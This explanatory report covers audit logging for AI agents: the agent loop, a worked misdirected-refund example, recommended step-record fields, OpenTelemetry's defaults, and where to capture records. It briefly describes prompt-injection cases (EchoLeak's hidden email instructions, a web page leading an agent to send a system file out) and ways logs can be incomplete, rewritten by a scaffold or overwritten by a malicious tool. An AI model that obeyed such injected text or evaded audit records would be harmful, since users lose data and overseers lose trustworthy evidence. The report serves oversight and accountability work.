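# Logging the reasoning and tool calls of AI agents for audit

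## What an AI agent does and why a request log misses it

An AI agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it use tools, over several steps, to work towards a goal. Besides answering questions with text, as a chatbot does, an agent can read files, query databases, send email and pay out money. A single request may set off dozens of these actions before a person looks at the outcome. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle routine office work.

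When an agent causes harm, somebody has to work out what happened and who was responsible. The evidence for that is an audit log, which records each task the agent carried out in enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct events later. The request logs that nearly all online software already keeps mostly lack this detail because of how agents work.

### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a payment. A layer of ordinary code around it, the scaffold, does that, in a cycle:

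1. The scaffold assembles an input context, which is everything it will send to the model in one call: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and the history so far.
2. The model works through the problem, often writing out a reasoning trace as it goes, and produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to do something.
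3. The scaffold runs the tool call, or refuses it, and collects the result.
4. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the input context and calls the model again.

A step is one model call and any tool calls it produces. A run is the whole sequence that starts with the request and normally ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Before the user's message is added, the input context already contains general instructions, tool descriptions, rules on which folders Codex may write to, any standing instructions from the user's own files, and the current folder. The user may have typed only one line of this input. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main output is often the code that Codex changes on the user's machine, while the closing message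 does little more than report that the work is done.

The documentation of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a small worked example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model calls for a test run, which shows three failures; it calls for the contents of two files; it edits one of them and has the tests run again; and then it reports success in a sentence. That makes four steps, of which the user's request and the final sentence show almost nothing. (Anthropic calls each of these steps a "turn". Bolin uses the same word for a whole run, so anyone comparing turn counts from two vendors should check which is which.)

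When the history in the input context approaches the model's size limit, Anthropic's scaffold replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, which returns only its final response. Even a full copy of the main conversation as it stands at the end may therefore lack both the input the model received at step 10 and the steps the subagent took.

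### The refund on order 4821

In a hypothetical example of this gap, an online shop runs a support agent licensed from a software firm. Customer 1107 has returned a coffee machine and writes, "Please refund order 4821." The shop pays refunds into payout accounts it keeps for customers, and it renumbered those accounts last spring. The agent makes six tool calls.

| | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
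| 1 | Look up order 4821 | €240, item returned, buyer is customer 1107 |
| 2 | Read the refund policy | Refunds under €250 need no human approval |
| 3 | Search the notes on customer 1107 | One note: pay refunds to account 70-3318 |
| 4 | Check account 70-3318 | Account is active |
| 5 | Pay €240 to account 70-3318 | Payment complete |
| 6 | Mark order 4821 as refunded | Order updated |

In the seventh step, the model writes a closing message telling the customer that the money is on its way. But the note dates from before the renumbering. Account 70-3318 now belongs to customer 2963, so the €240 for the coffee machine went to the wrong person. The check at call 4 passed because it tested only whether the account was active, not who owned it.

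Nobody attacked the shop and no code crashed. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a paper on securing agents that operate a user's own computer, calls this sort of failure "harmful misoperation", in which the agent turns a vague or only partly observed goal into an irreversible action the user never intended.

A web server's request log would keep one line for the whole affair. In the common format that Apache's *Log Files* sets out, it would look like this:

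```
203.0.113.24 - customer1107 [14/Sep/2026:10:42:07 +0000] "POST /support/chat HTTP/1.1" 200 312
```

The line gives the address of the customer's connection, a hyphen for a field with no value, the user name, the time, the request, a status code and the size of the reply in bytes. The status code 200 means success. An investigator can learn from it that customer 1107 sent something to the support page and got an answer. The line cannot answer any of these:

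- Did the agent pay anyone, and if so how much and into which account?
- Where did the account number come from, and how old was it?
- Did anything check the account before the payment, and for what?
- Why did the model settle on that account instead of asking the customer?
- Which model and which instructions were in use that morning?
- Who decided that €240 could leave the shop without a person's approval?

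Adding the text of the customer's message to the log would barely help, because nothing is wrong with the request "Please refund order 4821." The bad account number came in at the third tool call, after the customer's last message.

Logs of the model calls, where they exist, record much more of what the agent did. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't record full inputs and outputs until the customer turns this on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. With it on, the shop would have seven entries containing the text of every call, including the note. But AWS labels each entry with the identity of whoever called the model, which here is the shop's own software, not customer 1107. The shop would have to add its own label to mark the seven entries as one run. The payment would appear only as the result that the scaffold passed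 to the next model call.

### Four questions for an investigator

Someone who starts from the misdirected €240 and works backwards needs to know four things.

An audit needs to establish what the agent saw, which means the input context at each step. In the refund case, the most important input is the note. Without a record of this context, an accident and an attack can look identical. Attackers sometimes plant instructions or false data in material that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Li and colleagues point out that without a trace of the agent's decisions, investigators can hardly tell prompt injection from harmful misoperation afterwards. If a fraudster had written the note about account 70-3318, the request log would contain exactly the same line.

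*What did the agent decide, and on what stated grounds?* The grounds are only "stated" because a reasoning trace is text that the model produced and may not match what determined its output. The trace can still point an investigator to the note. Decisions also include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. If the log omits that the agent first tried a different email, ran into a policy check, changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

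Four of the six calls in the refund only read data. The other two had side effects, meaning they changed something outside the agent. One made the payment and the other updated the order's status. The log has to show more than that a payment happened. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that an auditor can reconstruct. An entry that reads "payment tool called", with no amount or account number, covers the payment but doesn't let an auditor reconstruct it.

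An investigator needs to know under whose authority an agent acted. When an agent pays a refund, for example, a customer asked for it, a policy let the agent pay it unsupervised, someone at the shop approved that policy, and a software firm supplied the agent with a payment tool. This sequence of people and agents is called a delegation chain, and it is easily lost. If one agent passes a task to another and the log holds only the second agent's actions, an investigator can see which agent carried out the task but not where it came from. Part of the chain also lies outside the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who own and approve them. The paper focuses more on the history of a model and its releases than on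 the steps of a run, but an investigator needs that history too. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to use configuration files and email threads to work out which version was live and who approved it.

Li and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently, asking what the agent saw, which decision path it followed, what authority it used and which outside component influenced the result. In the refund example, that component is the shop's store of notes, so the answer falls under what the agent saw. Nian and colleagues ask five questions, two of which go beyond the facts of the run: whether the agent complied with policy, and whether anyone can trust the evidence. Compliance has to be judged from the facts, and the log may not record enough of them. Suppose the shop forbids payments to any account that the buyer has not confirmed.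 If the log has no field for confirmations, the correct verdict is "undecidable", however many other events the log holds.

Nian and colleagues judge that questions of this kind cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems. That is plausible, but their position paper offers only an indirect measurement, a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. Security flaws are different from missing log entries, so the scan makes good logging in those projects seem unlikely but doesn't measure it.

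### Debugging traces and live monitoring

Many teams already record the steps of each run for debugging. These traces can look much like audit logs, but they serve a different purpose. Developers use them to find where the system is slow or breaks, and a fraction of the runs is enough for that. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, guidance from an open-source project for collecting such traces, a sample of 1% or less can often represent the rest of a high-volume system's data very accurately.

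An investigator needs one particular run, and if the shop keeps a random 1% of its traces, the chance that it still has the one for order 4821 is one in a hundred. Another method waits until a run is over and keeps every trace with an error or a long delay, but it would not select this one, since the refund finished promptly and without an error. OpenTelemetry lists rules against dropping data as one reason not to sample. Developers' tools also tend to leave out approvals. Ojewale and colleagues found that the systems engineers use to track model versions and experiments record technical history well but often omit who approved a change and why.

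Live monitoring has another purpose, to stop harm as it happens, and it need not leave any evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the moderation filter in a messaging app, which can delete an abusive message instantly without keeping a chat log. The paper notes that some cloud providers already offered business customers automated abuse checks with no stored logs.

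Monitoring requires immediate decisions, so it suits clear rules such as spending caps and forbidden tools. The refund broke no such rule, because the tool was allowed, the amount was under the limit and the account was active. A check that the account belonged to the buyer would have caught the error, but the shop had no such check and would need a record of the run to learn that it should add one. Monitoring and logging can share machinery, since a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs can also record it. But a company can have excellent monitoring and still keep no record for an investigator to examine later.

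### Where the idea comes from, and whose job it is

*Visibility into AI Agents* made an early case for agent logs, when agents still struggled with some simple tasks. Chan and colleagues looked at three ways for outsiders to learn what agents were doing: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs, defined as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. The logs were meant to help investigators trace harm to its source and tie an agent's behaviour to the choices of particular users. The paper did not call for immediate adoption of these measures, largely because detailed logs of an agent can amount to detailed surveillance of its user.

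Chan and colleagues also noted that no single party has all the information. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, can log how a tool affected the agent's behaviour. The tool's provider is better placed to log what the tool did. In the refund case, the payment system's records would show the transfer and the owner of the account, but nothing about the note.

By 2026 the proposal had grown into a general principle called auditability, which holds that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to establish whether the system followed the rules and who answers for a breach. Auditing is the process of establishing this. Auditability is the property of the system that makes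 auditing possible, and a company has to build it in beforehand because later analysis can't recover a field that the system didn't record.

The agent's developer has to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, and reasoning traces. The developer should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer has to adapt the logging to its own setting, protect the records from tampering, and connect them to alerts and its incident procedures. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them has to keep their records linked. A log that lacks the note about account 70-3318 is the software firm's fault if its scaffold could not store search results, and the shop's fault if the shop turned that storage off.

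## Choosing what to record at each step

Nobody can tell before a run which text an investigator will later need. The note about account 70-3318 looked like any other until the money went to the wrong customer. A developer who picks fields by imagining particular failures will therefore miss some. It works better to start from the kinds of cause an investigator has to tell apart and record the evidence that would distinguish them.

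### Three kinds of cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow this approach from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes that can range from a company's habits to one person's slip. For AI agents, they sort these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

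System factors are problems built into the agent that stay the same across tasks. They can lie in the training data, the training method, the standing instructions or the scaffold, and one such flaw can cause a whole class of incidents. Even the developer can find them hard to identify. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious to the company. It thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

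Contextual factors are specific to a run: how clear the task was, which tools were working, and what information the agent had. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes reaches a limit on lookups and gives generic advice instead. Testing the agent when demand is low won't reveal this problem.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent used the information it had. The framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. A programming agent that has to add payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring bills, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that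 agents think as humans do.

The misdirected refund has more than one kind of cause. The outdated note is a contextual factor, and so is a checking tool that reports whether an account is active but not who owns it. If the model took "active" to mean "correct", that was an error of understanding. Each cause suggests a different fix, such as cleaning up the notes, adding the owner to the tool's reply, or changing the instructions. The categories overlap at the edges, but Ezell and colleagues accept this because they want the sorting to lead to fixes.

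To test for these causes, they call for three kinds of information:

- *Activity logs* hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffold component, such as a filter that screens incoming text.
- *System documentation and access* covers versions, change logs and settings. After a serious incident it can extend to access to the model itself, so that investigators can run it again.
- *Tool information* covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, what state it was in and which errors it returned.

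Change logs are mainly useful for identifying system factors, and tool information for identifying contextual factors. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and basic metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three kinds of cause.

### What the public could not learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

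Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the failure from public information. They could tell that the malicious text came in through the inbox, and that the scaffold neither caught it nor stopped the confidential data from going out. But they could not tell why Copilot's filters failed, because the filters' design was not public. They also could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Separating the user's words more clearly from everyone else's might help in the first case but might make no difference in the second.

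To settle this, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, outputs and reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix. The company that runs the agent holds nearly all of this, and some of it exists only if the company chose to record it at the time.

### The fields of a step record

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default. The table lists the fields to record for a single step, based on their advice. It also includes approvals and refusals, which their framework does not list, because without them nobody can establish under whose authority an agent acted.

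| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Run and step identifiers, and the run that started this one | They put the entries in order and connect a subagent's work to the step that delegated it |
| Person who made the request, and agent that acted | They are the two ends of the delegation chain within the run |
| Start and end times | They let an investigator match the step to other systems' records, such as a bank's |
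| Exact model version | One product name can refer to different models in different months |
| Scaffold and instruction versions | They connect odd behaviour to a recent change |
| Settings, such as temperature and random seed | A replay needs them |
| Exact input context | It establishes what information the model had |
| Tool definitions | The model reads them too, and an attacker can hide instructions in them |
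| Output, including any reasoning trace | It holds the decision and the stated grounds |
| Tool arguments as sent | The scaffold may change the model's request before running it |
| Credential used (its name, never the secret) | It shows which permissions the agent was acting with |
| Full tool result | A shortened result may lack the one fact that mattered |
| Errors and repeated attempts | The agent may have changed course after a failure, or paid twice |
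| State before and after | It shows the side effect itself, whatever the tool reported |
| Approvals, refusals and policy checks | They show who or what let the action through |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and a seed is a number that fixes the starting point of that randomness. Recording both makes a replay more likely to match the original run but doesn't guarantee it.

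The state fields are needed because a tool's reply can leave out details of what happened, such as who received the money when the reply is "Payment complete". Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, including, for example, the contents of a shopping cart. Sometimes the agent's own log lacks this information. For example, if the log consists of screen snapshots from a web browser, it may not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

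An approval entry should name the rule or person that approved the action and, if it was a person, include what they saw on the screen. A manager who clicks "yes" under "Refund €240 for order 4821?" has approved something different from a manager who also saw the name of the account's owner. The log should also include refusals, as Nian and colleagues' email example showed.

Here is how the fifth step of the refund, the payment, might look with all these fields filled in. The names and versions are invented.

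```json
{
  "run_id": "run-0914-0388",
  "step": 5,
  "started_by_run": null,
  "start": "2026-09-14T10:42:29Z",
  "end": "2026-09-14T10:42:33Z",
  "requested_by": "customer 1107",
  "agent": "shop-support",
  "model": {
    "requested": "vendor-model-4",
    "answered": "vendor-model-4-2026-08-11"
  },
  "scaffold_version": "3.8.1",
  "instructions_version": "refunds-14",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.2, "seed": null},
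  "input_context": {
    "full_copy": "contexts/run-0914-0388/step-5",
    "fingerprint": "9c41...e07b",
    "history_shortened": false
  },
  "tool_definitions": "tools/support-22",
  "reasoning": "The note gives 70-3318 for refunds. The account is active and the amount is under the limit.",
  "tool_call": {
    "name": "pay_refund",
    "arguments_from_model": {
      "order": 4821, "amount": 240, "account": "70-3318"
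    },
    "arguments_sent": {
      "order": 4821, "amount": "240.00",
      "currency": "EUR", "account": "70-3318"
    },
    "credential": "support-agent-payments"
  },
  "approval": {
    "human": "not required",
    "rule": "refund policy, version 7: under EUR 250",
    "rule_approved_by": "head of customer service"
  },
  "result": {"status": "complete", "payment": "P-77120"},
  "errors": [],
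  "state_before": {
    "order_4821": "returned",
    "account_70-3318": {"owner": "customer 2963", "balance": "0.00"}
  },
  "state_after": {
    "order_4821": "returned",
    "account_70-3318": {"owner": "customer 2963", "balance": "240.00"}
  }
}
```

Anyone who compares the requester with the account's owner can see what went wrong. The scaffold got the owner's number from the payment system only to log it, and neither the model nor the refund policy used it. The order's status is still "returned" because the agent doesn't update it until step 6.

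The record does not show why the model chose that account. The reasoning trace mentions a note, but an investigator has to open the full copy of the input context to read the note, then go back to step 3 to see which search found it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the copy of the context, so it would no longer match if someone edited the copy later.

### Why the input context must be stored as sent

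Saving the conversation once, at the end of the run, takes less storage than recording every step, but that copy can differ from what the model received at a given step. Scaffolds can summarize older messages, cut long tool results, add the date or a stored memory to one call and leave it out of the next, or give different instructions to each agent in a team.

Suppose the conversation about the coffee machine had been long, and the scaffold had shortened the history before step 5. The full note reads "3 November 2025: pay refunds to account 70-3318", but the shortened history contains only "refund account 70-3318, active". The model's input for the payment decision would then no longer show that the account number is ten months old.

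If the shop saved only the full conversation, an investigator would find the date in it and conclude that the model had ignored a warning sign, a cognitive error in the terms of Ezell and colleagues. The shop might then rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. The context sent to the model would show that the date was already missing by step 5, so the shop needs to repair the scaffold's summary, which is a system factor.

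It is safer to save the exact input sent to the model at each step than to rebuild it later from its parts. Rebuilding works only if the team has kept the right version of every part, along with the code that combined them, and if that code always produces the same output from the same parts. Because each input repeats most of the one before, a log can store the repeated passages once, as long as it can restore the exact input for any step.

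### How much the inputs help

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to diagnose a failed run when parts of the record are missing. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with complete records, taken from 380 runs of three systems. Of the failures, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; 91 from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under one coordinating agent; and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that works on software. The tasks came from public tests of research, web use and programming.

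For every step, the record holds the full input context, the output and the raw tool logs. It also holds metadata about the run: the task, the agents' roles, prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code.

Three people with at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems labelled the failures. For each run, they named the responsible agent (or component, in a single-agent system) and the decisive step, which is the earliest step after which the failure could no longer be avoided. The decisive step is often later than the first mistake. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, the decisive step is the failed check.

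The annotators first worked alone, then discussed every case that any of them had found uncertain, and finally reviewed one another's labels until they all agreed. Their independent labels of where a run had gone wrong scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So even experienced people with the complete record disagreed fairly often.

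Chen and colleagues then had a language model look for the same two answers, and removed parts of the record to see how that affected its accuracy. In one method, the model received the record all at once. In the other, which they call agentic, it could open the inputs and outputs of individual steps as needed. In both, it also had the correct answer to the task or the result of the software tests. The table gives the share of runs in which the model was right.

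| Record available | Agent (agentic) | Step (agentic) | Agent (all at once) | Step (all at once) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Without inputs or metadata | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Removing the inputs alone reduced the agentic method's accuracy at finding the decisive step by more than a third. Removing both the inputs and the metadata reduced it from 0.30 to 0.17. The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is this same difference, expressed as a percentage of the lower figure. Accuracy at finding the responsible agent fell less, from 0.66 to 0.54, probably because an agent's role is often clear from its output.

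It is useful to know what is lost when metadata is missing, because metadata takes little storage. A team can store its agent's instructions, tool list and code once per version and refer to them from every run, whereas the input contexts grow with each step.

Even with everything available, the method picked the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better, so the differences between the rows are more useful to a log designer than the absolute scores. A better model may also guess more of what is missing, but some facts leave no trace in the outputs. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier collection that contains only the agents' outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of them.

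The method was also worse at finding decisive steps that came early in a run. In Magentic-One, it found 8% of those in the early phase, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those in the late phase. A bad plan at the start may do no visible damage until much later. In both Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, most decisive steps came early. Keeping only the last few steps before an error would save space, but it would discard the steps an investigator is most likely to need and least able to guess.

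Chen and colleagues also tested replay. Their method picked up to three suspect steps, reran the system up to each one, changed the input there to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the method did not have the correct answer to the task, replay raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 27.6%. The three-point gain is much smaller than the 11 points that the agentic method lost without inputs. Replay also requires a working copy of the whole environment.

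The paper concludes that output-only records mainly lack the "actual decision context" of each model call, and that missing reasoning text is less of a problem. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is harder to judge because no test removed only the reasoning text. The scores without inputs or metadata give it some indirect support, since they are close to those that earlier researchers reported for Who&When, which includes snippets of reasoning. A team that has to choose should probably record the input contexts first. However, these results come from three systems working on test questions, and nobody has run the same comparison on incidents that harmed real customers.

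The results also suggest a correction to Ezell and colleagues' framework, which lists user prompts and outside information only as evidence of contextual factors. Investigators also need this material to recognise cognitive errors, because they can't tell whether a model overlooked something without knowing whether the model received it.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

Many teams will use OpenTelemetry instead of designing their own format. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names, so different products can read the same data. Support for it is spreading. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of OpenTelemetry trace export for agents built on Claude.

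In OpenTelemetry, a span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and its fields are called attributes. Each attribute has a requirement level: required, conditionally required (usually if the information is available), recommended, or opt-in, which means software should leave it out unless the user asks for it.

The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* unconditionally requires only two attributes of a model call, the kind of operation and the provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, where these exist. The next table compares the conventions with the fields of a step record.

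| Field | Level in the conventions | In a default installation? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and kind of operation | Required | Yes |
| Requested model, conversation identifier | Required if available | Usually |
| Agent name and version | Required if available | If the application supplies them |
| Error type | Required after an error | Yes |
| Model that answered, temperature, token counts | Recommended | Usually |
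| Tool name and call identifier | Recommended | Usually |
| Standing instructions | Opt-in | No |
| Input and output messages | Opt-in | No |
| Tool definitions | Opt-in | No |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | No |
| Approvals; state before and after | No attribute for model calls or tool calls | No |

For the refund, a default installation would produce seven spans for model calls and six for tool calls, with times, token counts and names such as "execute_tool pay_refund". The web server's log has only a single line. From the spans, an investigator could see that the agent searched the customer's notes, checked an account and then paid a refund, but not the amount, the account number, the note or the model's stated reasons.

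OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default because messages are large and often contain personal data, and because the people who watch a system's performance shouldn't necessarily be able to read its customers' conversations. Its conventions describe two alternatives. A team can put the content on the spans, which suits testing before release, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive or large data.

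The second alternative fits an audit log better because it lets the team set separate access rules for the content. The conventions also advise running the code that uploads the content whether or not the system keeps the trace, so a team that samples 1% of its traces for debugging could still save the content of every run. However, the conventions list a standard way to write the reference from span to content as future work, so for now each team has to invent its own.

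Even with content recording turned on, the log can still be incomplete. The conventions allow software to shorten messages, so the log may not hold the context as it was sent. For documents that an agent retrieves through a search, the conventions ask for at least an identifier and a relevance score, but not the text. If the shop recorded only this minimum for its search for customer notes, the log would identify the note about account 70-3318 without containing it, and an investigator would have to assume that nobody had edited the note since.

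Logs can also omit repeated attempts. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, recommends that the span for a model call cover any automatic retries, which makes a call that failed once and then succeeded appear as a single success. This is sensible for measuring delays, but with a payment tool it could hide a double payment, so an audit log should record each attempt separately.

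Developers also need to take care when turning on content recording. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the documentation for a Python library, calls the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, while Holloran gives a name without the word "MESSAGE". A developer who sets the wrong one may get no warning. In NVIDIA's guardrails product, tracing always records temperature and token counts, but it records message text only if the developer also requests it. Its traces can therefore look complete when they contain no message text, so a developer should open a few to check.

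The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry now maintains them in a separate repository, `semantic-conventions-genai` (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that messages, instructions and tool arguments were still opt-in, and that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change.

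Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database company that has tracked the versions. OpenTelemetry advises that older software keep using the old names unless the user asks for the new ones, so two services in the same company can record the same fact under different names. An investigator who searches for only one name will miss part of the evidence. The simplest precaution is to store the version of the conventions in every run record.

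## Choosing where to capture the record and checking that it is complete

The step record for the payment on order 4821 combines facts from two systems. The scaffold supplied the tool call and the model's stated reasons, and the payment system supplied the identity of the owner of account 70-3318. People building an audit log have to choose where to capture each fact, and auditors need to check which program wrote it.

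### Five places to capture a record

A company can build logging into the scaffold or intercept what passes between the scaffold and its surroundings. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Interception needs no changes to the agent's code, but it captures only what enters or leaves the scaffold.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
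| The scaffold's own logging | Input contexts, reasoning traces, tool calls, approvals, run and step identifiers | Anything the scaffold's code drops; anything a tool did beyond its reply |
| A gateway between scaffold and model | Each input as sent to the model; each output, with any reasoning trace the provider returns | Changes the scaffold makes to a tool call before running it; a final tool result that never goes back to the model |
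| The tool server | Arguments as they arrived, results, errors, repeated attempts | The reason for the call; actions that use another route |
| The operating system or cloud account | Programs started, files opened, network connections, changes to cloud resources | The reason; what happens inside another company's systems |
| The service that receives the action | The side effect itself, its time, the credential used | The reason; what the agent read elsewhere; attempts that never arrived |

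The scaffold's log is least complete when one tool call does many things. If an agent asks to run a script, the scaffold logs one call, but the script may open files, start other programs and contact outside servers. Most of an agent's actions can happen inside such calls. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that runs many operations at once and expected the tool to handle 5% to 30% of the agent's actions, but it handled 86%.

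Logging from the operating system can fill this gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the system. The monitor logs new processes, opened files and network connections, and copies the agent's traffic with the model before encryption and after decryption. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server, and the monitor captured the whole sequence from the page request to the transfer. Across three programming tasks, the monitor slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

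Such monitors can also follow an action from one program to another. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a chain of events that the application's own trace had missed, in which information passed between processes through a file. But low-level capture has size limits. The monitor in *AgentLoupe* (2026) keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured piece of encrypted traffic, so it may cut off a long input context.

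Cloud platforms often split the evidence between logs. Microsoft's documentation for one of its Azure agents describes a log of every tool call, model call, handoff between agents and approval decision. A separate Activity Log records the creation, modification or deletion of the agent itself. An investigator who exports only the agent's log could miss that somebody reconfigured the agent shortly before the incident.

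### Why a record from outside the agent is stronger evidence

If the scaffold writes the only record, a fault in the scaffold can affect both the run and the record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that only the scaffold wrote the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log written by the framework. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same classification for 15 of the 16.

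They also found a gap that nobody had planted. The programming agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call per model reply. When a model sent several, the scaffold rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although every record looked complete.

Dai and colleagues noticed the missing replies because they kept a second log outside the scaffold, which recorded its traffic with the model and its actions on the machine. They then compared the two logs to find events the scaffold had omitted, which appeared only in the outside log, and events it had invented or rewritten, which appeared only in its own log. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for invented or rewritten events raised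 no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A hash chain would not have exposed the missing replies, because an entry that the scaffold never wrote leaves no break in the chain.

A single outside log may still not be enough. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed software test results to passes before they reached either the model or the scaffold's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. But the machine's log had recorded the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

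The agent may also be able to edit its own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts this with an operating system, where the kernel, not the process being audited, writes the audit trail.

Who runs the outside log also matters. A gateway run by an organization's own engineers guards against errors in the scaffold, but not against an organization that wants to hide something. The model provider's copy is more independent. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their own log exactly.

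Most outside records lack the reason for an action because the systems that write them never receive it. To pay a refund, the payment system needs a credential, an amount and an account number, but not the note or the model's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about operating systems, to which an agent that writes a script to analyse data looks just like a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one.

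The model gateway is the exception, since it sits outside the scaffold but still captures the agent's stated reasons. For the shop, a sensible minimum would be a model gateway to record what the agent saw and decided, the payment system's log for what the agent did, and the scaffold's log for approvals and versions.

### Joining the records

These three logs are of little use until an investigator can tell which entries belong together. The simplest way to link them is for the scaffold to create an identifier at the start of a run and attach it to every request it sends. The payment system would then store `run-0914-0388`, step 5, beside payment P-77120. Each entry also needs the identifier of its parent, the step that caused it. OpenTelemetry's trace and span identifiers can serve this purpose within a company.

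Ordinary code should create these identifiers, not the model, which might miscopy or invent one. In Theodoro's live test, the software library that sent each request attached the identifiers, and the model could not alter them.

Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match entries by their content and time. The monitor of Zheng and colleagues uses three clues to connect a model's reply to later activity:

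- whether the agent's process started the program in question
- whether the activity came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply
- whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the activity

This can work on a single machine, but it is much less safe for a shop that pays two refunds of €240 in the same minute.

Clocks also differ between systems. Suppose the scaffold sent a payment request at 10:42:29 and received the reply at 10:42:33, but the payment system logged the payment at 10:42:26. The payment appears to come before the request. It must have happened between the request and the reply, so the payment system's clock was three to seven seconds slow. The investigator can correct the payment system's other entries from that morning, but should keep the original times and note the correction separately. Parent identifiers show which event led to which, even when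 the clocks are wrong.

### Who asked, and what the credential allowed

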